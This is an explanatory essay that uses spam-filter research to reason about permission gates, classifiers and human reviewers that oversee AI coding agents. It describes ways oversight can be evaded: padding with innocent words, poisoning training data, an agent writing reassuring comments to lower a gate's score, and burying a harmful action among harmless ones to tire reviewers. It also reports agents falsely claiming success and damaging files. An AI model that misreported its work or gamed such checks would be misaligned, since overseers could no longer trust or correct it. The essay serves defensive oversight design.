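A single word can be strong evidence of spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports that the word "click" appeared in 79.7% of his spam and 1.2% of his real mail, so a match multiplied the odds of spam by about 66. But deleting every message with that word would have lost about one real message in 83. Graham wrote rules like this for about six months. He found the last few per cent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more real mail.

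SpamAssassin, an open-source filter from 2001, gives each rule a weight in points. It adds up the points of the rules that match a message and treats the message as spam if the total is 5 or more. Suppose a message begins "Dear Friend" and offers the reader 20 million US dollars. The weights below come from a 2013 version of Apache's *SpamAssassin score file*.

| Rule | What it matches | Points |
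|---|---|---|
| DEAR_FRIEND | the greeting "Dear Friend" | 2.577 |
| MILLION_USD | a mention of millions of US dollars | 3.247 |
| Total | | 5.824 |

Neither rule alone would flag the message, but together they exceed the threshold. Some rules have negative weights. If the message had passed only through mail servers that the recipient's system trusts, the rule ALL_TRUSTED would subtract one point, and the message would get through with a total of 4.824. Adding up weights can still produce false alarms, since a charity that greets its donors as "Dear Friend" and reports raising a million US dollars could also score 5.824.

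The threshold can differ between users. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* describes 5 as "quite aggressive" and suggests 8 or 10 for internet providers. It advises against automatically deleting spam, or at least any that scores below 15. An agent's gate could similarly log actions with low scores, ask a person about higher ones and block the highest.

Spreading the evidence over many rules also limits the damage from one bad rule. On 1 January 2010, a SpamAssassin rule meant to catch dates in the distant future began to match most new mail, adding up to 3.6 points to each message. That wasn't enough by itself to mark a message as spam, but a legitimate message could then reach the threshold with only 1.4 more points, and Apache SpamAssassin told users to correct the rule immediately.

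### Where the weights come from

Volunteers sort their own mail into spam and real messages, then run every rule over it. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a collection of about a million messages from around 15 people. A program tries a set of rule weights, compares the resulting verdicts with the volunteers' labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The developers aimed for about one false positive in 2,500 real messages.

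Because the program fits all the weights together, one weight can look wrong on its own. For example, SpamAssassin has rules that fire at different levels of a separate word-probability score. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that the rule for a score near 80% may add more points than the rule for 99%. Messages at 99% usually match many other rules, so they need fewer points from the 99% rule.

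The weights also depend on which other evidence is available. SpamAssassin's score file therefore has four columns, for use with or without the word-probability score and with or without online checks. The rule for millions of dollars was worth 3.799 points when neither was available and 3.247 when both were.

### Graham's word probabilities

Graham replaced handwritten rules with word counts. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 real ones, and calculated a spam probability for each word that occurred often enough. If *s* is the number of times a word occurs per spam message and *h* is the number of times it occurs per real message, then

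*p* = *s* / (*s* + 2*h*)

Doubling *h* lowers the spam probability of a word that also occurs in real mail. Graham also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so no single word could decide whether a message was spam.

For a new message, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. With three words, the formula is

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ / (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃))

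Suppose a colleague writes "Sorry I missed your promotion party" and uses the word "example" later in the message. The table uses Graham's probabilities for three of these words and ignores the rest. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by *p* / (1 − *p*), and its weight is the base-10 logarithm of that factor.

| Word | Spam probability | Multiplies the odds by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| promotion | 0.99 | 99 | +2.00 |
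| sorry | 0.082 | 0.090 | −1.05 |
| example | 0.034 | 0.035 | −1.46 |
| Together | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.51 |

"Promotion" alone gives a 99% probability of spam. Adding "sorry" lowers it to about 90%, and then adding "example" lowers it to 24%, below Graham's threshold of 90%. A tripwire that fired on "promotion" would have stopped the message whatever else it contained.

The weights add up as they do in SpamAssassin. The general method is called naive Bayes, and its formula is

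log(odds of spam) = log(P(spam) / P(real)) + the sum of log(P(word | spam) / P(word | real)) over the words

The first term is the base rate, expressed as odds. Graham's formula leaves it out, which amounts to assuming that half of all mail is spam. For the earlier company, where one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, this term would be about −3, so the weights of the words in an action would need to add up to +3 before the action was as likely to be dangerous as safe.

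The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within spam and within real mail. If "sex" has a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, Graham's formula gives a message containing both a probability of 0.9997. But the second word adds little evidence if the two often appear together. SpamAssassin's fitting program can reduce this double counting by dividing the points between overlapping rules.

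Graham overstated his case when he called his number an actual probability and therefore better than a SpamAssassin score. The doubling, the limits and the independence assumption all distort the result, and he noted that few messages ended up in the middle of the range. Anyone using such a number to decide whether a review is worthwhile would first have to check it against labelled cases.

Word counts can nevertheless reveal evidence that a person would not think of. In Graham's mail, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The counts also reflect one person's mail. "Lisp", a programming language he used, often appeared in his real mail and never in his spam. One of the few spam messages that got through contained "perl", "python" and "morris", the name of a friend. Graham expected that most other people's filters would have caught the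 same message.

### Independent tests

Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. Even if he tested the filter on all of his roughly 4,000 real messages, finding no false positives is compatible with losing up to about one real message in 1,300. The result also came from a single mailbox.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) tested 53 spam filters in 2005. Each filter received messages one at a time in order of arrival, classified each as spam or legitimate, and was then given the correct label (Cormack and Lynam, 2005, *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*). The public collection combined 39,399 real messages, mostly from the energy company Enron, with 52,790 spam messages. Another collection, "Mr. X", was one person's mailbox of 49,086 messages.

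| Filter | Public: real mail lost | Public: spam missed | Mr. X: real mail lost | Mr. X: spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin as installed | 0.06% | 39.5% | 0.02% | 11.7% |
| SpamAssassin's word probabilities alone | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.49% | 1.0% |
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.5% | 0.08% | 6.5% |
| Best filter overall (ijsSPAM2) | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.52% | 0.34% |

None of the filters matched Graham's reported rates on any of the four main collections, but several came close enough to be very useful. SpamAssassin missed far less spam when it used word probabilities than with its standard settings, but it lost more real mail. The organisers didn't allow online checks, which put SpamAssassin at a disadvantage.

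Results also varied between mailboxes. In a third collection, where only 11% of the messages were spam, Bogofilter lost none of the 6,231 real messages but missed 73% of the spam.

Mr. X had reported the filter's mistakes while reading mail, but Cormack and Lynam later found 421 spam messages still labelled as real. Uncorrected, these labels would have made the best filters' false positive rates look more than ten times too high. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) warns that a lack of complaints doesn't show that a filter sorted a message correctly. An agent's owner could make the same mistake by treating every approved action as harmless.

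Unlike a plain word rule, a score lets its owner reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In results published by NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, a filter called SpamProbe missed 0.65% of spam at a setting that lost 1% of real mail, 2.8% at one that lost 0.1%, and about 15% at one that lost 0.01%. The 15% figure is very uncertain, with a range of 2% to 59%.

### Which mistake costs more

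Spam filter developers generally preferred letting spam through to blocking legitimate mail. Someone who receives an advertisement can delete it in a second, but may never learn that a job offer went to the spam folder. Graham judged losing legitimate mail to be about ten times as bad as receiving spam for most users. He also noticed that a better filter makes each false positive more dangerous, because people stop checking what it catches.

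SpamAssassin's test reports use a higher ratio. One of their measures compares the cost of having no filter with the cost of using one, and counts each lost message as 50 missed ones. In the example in Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, the filter lost 9 real messages and missed 688 of 27,908 spam messages, so the measure is

27,908 / (50 × 9 + 688) = 24.5

By this measure, the filter reduced the harm from spam to about one twenty-fifth of its original level. The nine lost messages account for 40% of the remaining harm.

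Unlike in spam filtering, a miss is often worse than a false alarm when an agent's actions are dangerous, because a miss may let the agent delete a client's photographs, while a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's time. A threshold chosen to avoid blocking real mail would therefore let too many dangerous actions through.

Because dangerous actions are rare, there is still a limit to how far the threshold is worth lowering. Suppose a detector with SpamProbe's error rates checked the earlier company's 10,000 daily actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Raising its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would add about 90 false alarms a day and catch one more dangerous action about every five days, or roughly 420 extra reviews for each extra catch. At a minute per review, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if catching one more dangerous action is worth more than about seven hours of work,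 even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

### Altered spelling and text in images

Once filters began to count "Viagra" as a sign of spam, senders started writing "vi@gra". Graham expected such spellings to soon become stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because people almost never use them in ordinary mail. But his filter gave unknown words a spam probability of 0.4, slightly on the innocent side, so each new variant disguised the word until enough examples had arrived.

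Handwritten rules for particular spellings go out of date. The 2013 SpamAssassin file disables rules named after "l0an", "p1ll" and "c0mpany" by giving them zero points, probably because few senders still used those spellings. Rules for ordinary sales language can also become less useful. SpamAssassin later cut the score for a rule about bad credit from about 2.4 points to 0.1. Normalising characters before matching covers many variants at once, and SpamAssassin extended its own normalisation in 2015.

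Some spammers put their text inside an image, where a word filter can't read it. SpamAssassin responded partly by scoring the form of the message. In 2013, it gave about 2.2 points to a message that contained a GIF image but no web links. A funny picture from a friend could match that rule too, so the rule is useful only when its score is added to the scores from other rules.

### Padding with innocent words

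Innocent words lower the score, so a sender can add them to a spam message. Graham argued in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that a filter that counts every word is easy to fool with a large block of random text. Partly for this reason, he counted only the 15 most telling words, although strongly innocent words can still fill those places.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used logistic regression, which also adds up word weights but fits all the weights jointly to predict the labels. The table gives the best result for each way of choosing words.

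| How the sender chose the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | made the message look worse | made the message look worse |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search using test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search using test messages | 29 | 9 |

Random words backfired because spam already contained so many of them. The searches needed access to the filter's classifications. The quick search needed about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, and the thorough one needed over 60,000.

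A more accurate filter can be easier to defeat. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any words were added to the spam, but it gave some words much larger weights, so a sender who found those words needed fewer of them to get past the filter.

The word counts are estimates from the filters' weights. The filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail, far more than most users would accept. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a 5% rate and found the filters even more vulnerable.

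### What retraining recovered

In a second experiment, Lowd and Meek padded the spam in a test set with words from the searches. The filters blocked between 63% and 99.9% less spam than before. The researchers then retrained the filters on 5,000 more messages, padding the spam among them in the same way and giving them extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much padded spam as the original filters had blocked without padding, with differences of no more than 1.4%.

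This is a best-case result, because the sender had no chance to search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek also chose the extra weight that gave the best results on their test data, and they called the experiment preliminary. They concluded that retraining works if the filter's owner can do it faster than senders can find new words.

A filter that learns from padded spam can also start to treat innocent words as suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews a test in which padding reduced a filter's precision from 84% to 67%, because the filter began to flag more real mail. One suggested remedy is to treat common words as neutral, since any spammer can guess them.

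A sender may also try to corrupt a filter's training. Nelson showed in 2008 that someone who controls 1% of the training messages can make a filter unusable by filling those messages with ordinary words. The owner then has to switch the filter off or lose real mail. One of the two defences in the study greatly reduced the effect.

A gate on an agent's tool calls that subtracted points for reassuring words would have the same weakness as these filters. The agent writes the text of those calls, so a comment such as "routine clean-up of temporary files" could lower the score of a dangerous command. A plain ask rule for `rm` has no negative weights, so no added comment can cancel it. The safest reasons for lowering a score are facts the agent can't write itself, such as the command running in a sandbox.

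### Evidence outside the text

A sender can change a message's wording more easily than the reputation of the server that sends it. SpamAssassin's online checks look up the server and any web links in lists of known spam sources, and compare the message with databases of reported spam. Other checks, such as SPF and DKIM, test whether a server may send mail for the address shown.

Apache SpamAssassin tested its rules in July 2009 with and without online checks. Neither version used word probabilities.

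| | Real mail flagged | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Without online checks | 0.98% | 20.1% |
| With online checks | 0.33% | 0.47% |

The outside evidence reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. On smaller sets of test mail, the measure with the 50-to-1 ratio rose from 4.4 to 54.4. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the online checks if some of the mail was already old, because the lists of spam sources could have been updated by then.

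These rates change over time. The test results released with Apache SpamAssassin 4.0.2 in 2025 show 2.75% of real mail flagged and 13.9% of spam missed, again with online checks but no word probabilities. Both the mail and the rules had changed, so the figures don't show which caused the difference.

In the 2009 test with online checks, 94% of the messages were spam and precision was 99.98%. At the earlier company's base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 23%.

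An agent's gate can use similar outside evidence, such as whether the company has sent data to an address before or whether a folder has a backup. Kekatos and colleagues' check for unfamiliar payment recipients is an example.

### Detecting false reports of success

Word statistics can also catch an agent that tells a customer "your refund has been processed" when no refund exists. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. The main test used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program checks the final state of the database to determine whether the agent completed the task. The agents failed 1,730 times, and 616 of these were false successes.

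The detector counts words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and combines the weighted counts using many small decision trees. Advani compared it with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by flagging the runs that each ranked most suspicious.

| Runs flagged | Detector recall | Detector precision | Judge recall | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
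| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

If the detector flagged 10% of runs, a reviewer would find a false success in half of the flagged runs. The detector took about 1 millisecond per run, and the judge took about 4 seconds.

The judge's precision isn't comparable with the detector's because false successes made up nearly half of the runs used to evaluate the judge, but only about 7% of those used to evaluate the detector. At a 7% base rate and a 10% flag rate, the judge's recall would be about 15%, close to the reported figure, but its precision would fall from 58% to about 10%. The detector's advantage is therefore larger than it appears in the table.

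Confident language misled the judges. Advani tried five models with several prompts, and they rated runs containing words such as "successfully" as more complete whether or not the agent had done the work. Even giving the best judge the full task specification didn't help. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The detector's recall is probably lower on unfamiliar tasks. Advani measured the chance that the detector ranks a random false success above a random real success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.94 when the training and test runs could share tasks and 0.83 when they could not. The recall figures in the table fit the higher score. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, 0.83 would mean a recall of about 30% at a 5% flag rate, still well above the judge's. A simple weighted sum of words scored 0.85 on new tasks, so the decision trees weren't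 necessary.

Another concern is that the detector could have partly relearned the text patterns Advani used to label failed runs as false successes or admitted failures. A failed run counted as a false success if its last message contained a phrase such as "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot". However, a person agreed with 91.5% of 200 labels, and the detector scored 0.92 even without the last message.

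Advani also tested a detector on 1,879 runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps. Here the labels came from a database and the detector read only the sequence of calls, so the labels shared no words with the detector's input. The detector scored 0.95, but it had to separate false claims from admitted failures rather than from real successes, which is an easier distinction for a company to make.

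Like spam filters, the detector depends on the vocabulary it learned. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, it scored only about 0.67. The weighted sum scored 0.69 and recovered to about 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new subject. Training on runs by 2024 models and testing on runs by newer models gave a score of 0.73.

Changed wording was also a problem. Advani had a model rewrite the last message of 50 admitted failures as a confident claim of success, and the detector flagged ten of them. The rewritten messages claim a success that never happened, so the detector was arguably right about those ten and missed the other 40, although Advani counts the ten as errors caused by the rewriting.

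If only one run in 100 were a false success, and the detector had the same error rates as it did at a 10% flag rate, about 12% of the runs it flagged would be false successes. A program with access to the database can instead check whether the refund exists, and Advani recommends such direct checks where mistakes have serious consequences.

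## How human reviewers respond to many alarms

The earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous actions that reach them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which people caught only 13.6%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, but that term covers at least three causes of poor review:

- **Habituation:** people respond less to an alarm the more often they have seen it.
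- **Overload:** people get more alarms than they can consider properly.
- **Rare targets:** people who almost never see a real danger tend to miss it when it comes, even if they have plenty of time.

These causes need different remedies. Redesigning the prompt may counter habituation, but it doesn't reduce overload. Dropping alarms at random reduces overload, but real dangers remain just as rare among the alarms that are left.

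### Familiar browser warnings

A browser shows a full-page warning when a website may install malware, may be a fake that steals passwords, or can't prove its identity. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) recorded how people responded to about 25 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox.

Most users in this study heeded five of the six types of warning, although laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore such warnings. Users continued past 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23.2% of Chrome's. The exception was Chrome's identity warning, which users dismissed 70.2% of the time, compared with 33.0% for Firefox's. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of identity warnings without reading them, well above both figures.

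The warnings' precision may explain part of the difference. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, whereas an identity warning often means only that a harmless site is badly set up. Someone who has learned this may be sensible to continue past the warning.

The table shows the three main reasons for Chrome's identity warning.

| Reason | Share of warnings | Users who continued | Time for about half of the clicks |
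|---|---|---|---|
| The browser doesn't trust the certificate's issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| The certificate is for another site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| The certificate has expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt found that users dismissed the most common warning fastest and most often, which is consistent with habituation. The evidence is indirect because they compared kinds of warning rather than tracking individual people over repeated warnings. They also suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because it usually appears on a site that worked before.

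Saved answers make such rates hard to compare. Suppose a user turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Chrome showed a warning every time, so it would record nine dismissals out of ten warnings, or 90%. Firefox saved the first answer by default, so it would record one dismissal out of two warnings, or 50%, for the same behaviour.

### Repeated reminders in medical records

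Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked directly for habituation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* and found no clear sign of it. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, whose software showed them about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug-safety alerts.

If clinicians become habituated to a reminder, they should accept it less often over time. Of six new reminders with enough data, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the decline may have another cause, since patients who come late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere.

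Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been used to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to a new alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The evidence for overload was stronger. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

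Taken literally, the 30% figure means that adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. The table sets both quantities to 100 for a clinician who gets one reminder per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each one | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 140 |
| 3 | 49 | 147 |
| 4 | 34 | 137 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 |

The total peaks at three reminders per visit, and the median clinician got 3.2. But the 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, so it may not hold when one clinician gets more reminders. No one checked which reminders deserved acceptance, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions.

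Other evidence on overload is mixed. In a randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, each extra public-health message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But they also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

After clinicians overrode a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. Reviewers probably respond similarly when an ask rule fires on the same clean-up command every day.

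### Dangers that seldom appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (reported in Fleck and Mitroff, 2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*).

A tripwire makes dangerous actions a larger share of what the reviewer sees. At the company described earlier, 0.1% of all actions are dangerous, compared with about 4% of those that trigger an alarm. Dangerous actions are still rare enough at 4% that reviewers may miss many of them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

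Fleck and Mitroff tested whether people fail to see rare targets or just answer too quickly. Twenty participants looked for a tool among everyday objects, and half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. In the group without the key, misses rose from 10% when targets were common to 31% when they were rare. In the group with it, they rose from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants apparently often noticed the target just after answering wrongly. A developer who realises a second too late that a command was dangerous can correct the mistake only if the software can stop or undo the command.

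Haste probably doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review attempts to reduce these misses and report that making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

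Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But the miss rates may not carry over to permission prompts, because a short command isn't hidden among other objects. The experiments are more relevant to long commands with one dangerous part.

### What security analysts report

Analysts in security operations centres check alarms from an organisation's computers. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The survey respondents confirmed that their tools raise many false alarms, which people must check by hand. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured error rate, and the study can't show how many attacks analysts miss because of false alarms.

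Not everyone agrees that false alarms do much damage. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study arguing that they don't significantly affect how security centres operate.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. It takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. Anthropic published the data when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscription plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

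The 97% figure alone doesn't establish that, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which a careful person would approve. At the earlier company, about 4% of alarms are real, so the approval rate would hardly differ between a perfect reviewer (about 96%) and someone who approved every prompt without reading it (100%).

The rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything, but they may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. A command such as `npm test` gives them much less to disagree with.

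Repeated approvals don't show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver work, and argues that software shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically next time.

### The test with 1,053 people

To measure attention, researchers need to show people a command they should refuse. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

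Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, overload and the rarity of dangerous commands (each tester saw only one) could all have contributed to this decline, and the experiment can't separate them. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, which would explain part of the decline.

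Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue during the session doesn't explain most of the misses. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their everyday work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

The second possibility is a serious limitation. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another laboratory study, 53% of all participants continued past a warning, but only 36% of those using their own bank passwords did. Developers would probably be more careful with their own files than Anthropic's testers were, though nobody knows how much more.

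Anthropic was also arguing for its own automatic alternative, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's article. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

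Anthropic's data come from real sessions rather than an artificial setting. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is imperfect because a model graded the harm, people who use the two modes may do different kinds of work, and flagged sessions may not be typical.

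### How users avoid the prompts

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one allow rule, which gives the agent standing permission to run shell commands. Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

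Users can also turn off the questions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the software had approved actions automatically, a setting commonly called "YOLO mode". Some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how much automatic approval increases the risk, because they leave out sessions where nothing went wrong.

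Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no system they surveyed had a systematic way to narrow it again. A permission granted for one afternoon's work may still apply months later on a different project.

### The protection of the whole chain

A tripwire prevents harm only if the rule fires and the reviewer then refuses the action. The share of dangerous actions that the whole chain stops is therefore the rule's recall multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate. With the earlier company's recall of 90% and the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, this is

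0.90 × 0.136 = 0.122, or about 12%

Of the ten dangerous actions a day, the rule would flag nine and the reviewers would stop about one.

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | the earlier assumption | 72% |
| 17% | testers early in a session | 15% |
| 13.6% | all testers | 12% |
| 5% | testers after 50 or more prompts | 4.5% |

These results are only illustrative, because the 90% is made up and the catch rates come from a test environment with different prompts. The multiplication assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching every kind of danger. A word rule tends to catch actions with alarming words, such as `rm -rf`, which people may also find easier to recognise. The true result would then be higher than 12%. It could also be lower, for example if the reviewers had to answer hundreds of alarms a day.

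By this calculation, doubling the catch rate would double the protection, but raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only about one percentage point.

A low catch rate also makes each alarm harder to justify. With a one-minute review and a catch rate of 80%, the earlier company's average alarm was worth raising if a missed danger would do harm equal to more than 29 minutes of work. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about 171 minutes. It is lower if reviewers approve the action after a two-second glance instead of a one-minute review.

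### When more escalation makes things worse

The tiring reviewer in Turan's simulation can handle *C* reviews before reliability starts to fall. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

If *C* is 25, reliability is 100% up to the 25th review and 60% at the 45th. It reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th and stays there.

Turan applied this formula to 125 agent actions. A program gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through if the program allowed it or the tired reviewer approved it. With a *C* of 25, the best result came from escalating 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating everything let 57% through.

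If the program escalates 64% of actions, the reviewer does 80 reviews instead of 125. The program then allows some dangerous actions, but the reviewer does only 15 reviews, rather than 60, after their reliability has fallen to its lowest level.

The model implies a simple test for whether one more alarm helps while reliability is falling. Let *p* be the chance that the extra action is dangerous and *r* the reviewer's current reliability. Let *d* be the reliability lost on each later review, and *D* the number of dangerous actions still to come. The alarm prevents more harm than it causes only if

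*p* × *r* > *d* × *D*

In Turan's model, *d* is 0.02. With ten dangerous actions still to come, the right-hand side is 0.2, so an alarm with a 4% chance of being real would do more harm than good.

This result depends entirely on the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan acknowledges that extra escalation does harm because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer never rests, and two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, but they started at about 17%, while the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. Their results support the direction of Turan's curve, but not its level or shape.

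If reviewers do tire, an attacker could exploit this by surrounding a harmful action with harmless ones. Turan simulated this with two policies and found that escalating less delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. When the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, but after about 250 it succeeded around 80% of the time, which was also the first policy's maximum.

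### Fewer prompts and grouped decisions

The obvious remedy is to ask reviewers less often. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to estimate, before introducing a system, how many warnings it will raise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions run and asking only about risky ones. It also hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as requests accumulate, but leaves this for others to test.

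Evidence that removing alarms improves attention is weaker than it may look, because override rates can fall without any change in attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before irrelevant ones were removed and 86% afterwards. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will still override 43 of the remaining 50, which is exactly 86%.

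If Anthropic's figures carried over to real work, cutting the number of prompts would at best raise the catch rate from about 5% to about 17%. That would more than triple the number of dangerous actions stopped, but most would still get through. Fewer prompts may also improve reviewers' habits over months, which a single test session can't measure.

Removing repeated alarms is probably the safest first step. In the clinical study, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. An agent's gate could avoid repeat prompts by saving an approval for one exact command in one folder. A broader permission, such as one for every Python program, would remove more prompts but also let dangerous actions run without review.

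Software can also combine several decisions into one. For example, a gate can list ten files for deletion and request one approval for all of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends confirming the goal and scope before a task starts. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people consider such questions.

Neither finding shows that grouping catches more dangerous actions. If a client's photographs are the eighth item in a list of ten, the reviewer has to spot a rare dangerous item among harmless ones. An agent may also depart from a plan after the reviewer approves it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task.

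### Prompts that state the effect

A reviewer can't make a good decision if the prompt doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its 290 reports. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

A prompt for `rm -rf client-photos` could show that the command will delete 412 photographs that have no backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can reverse an action, but warns that more information doesn't always make oversight easier.

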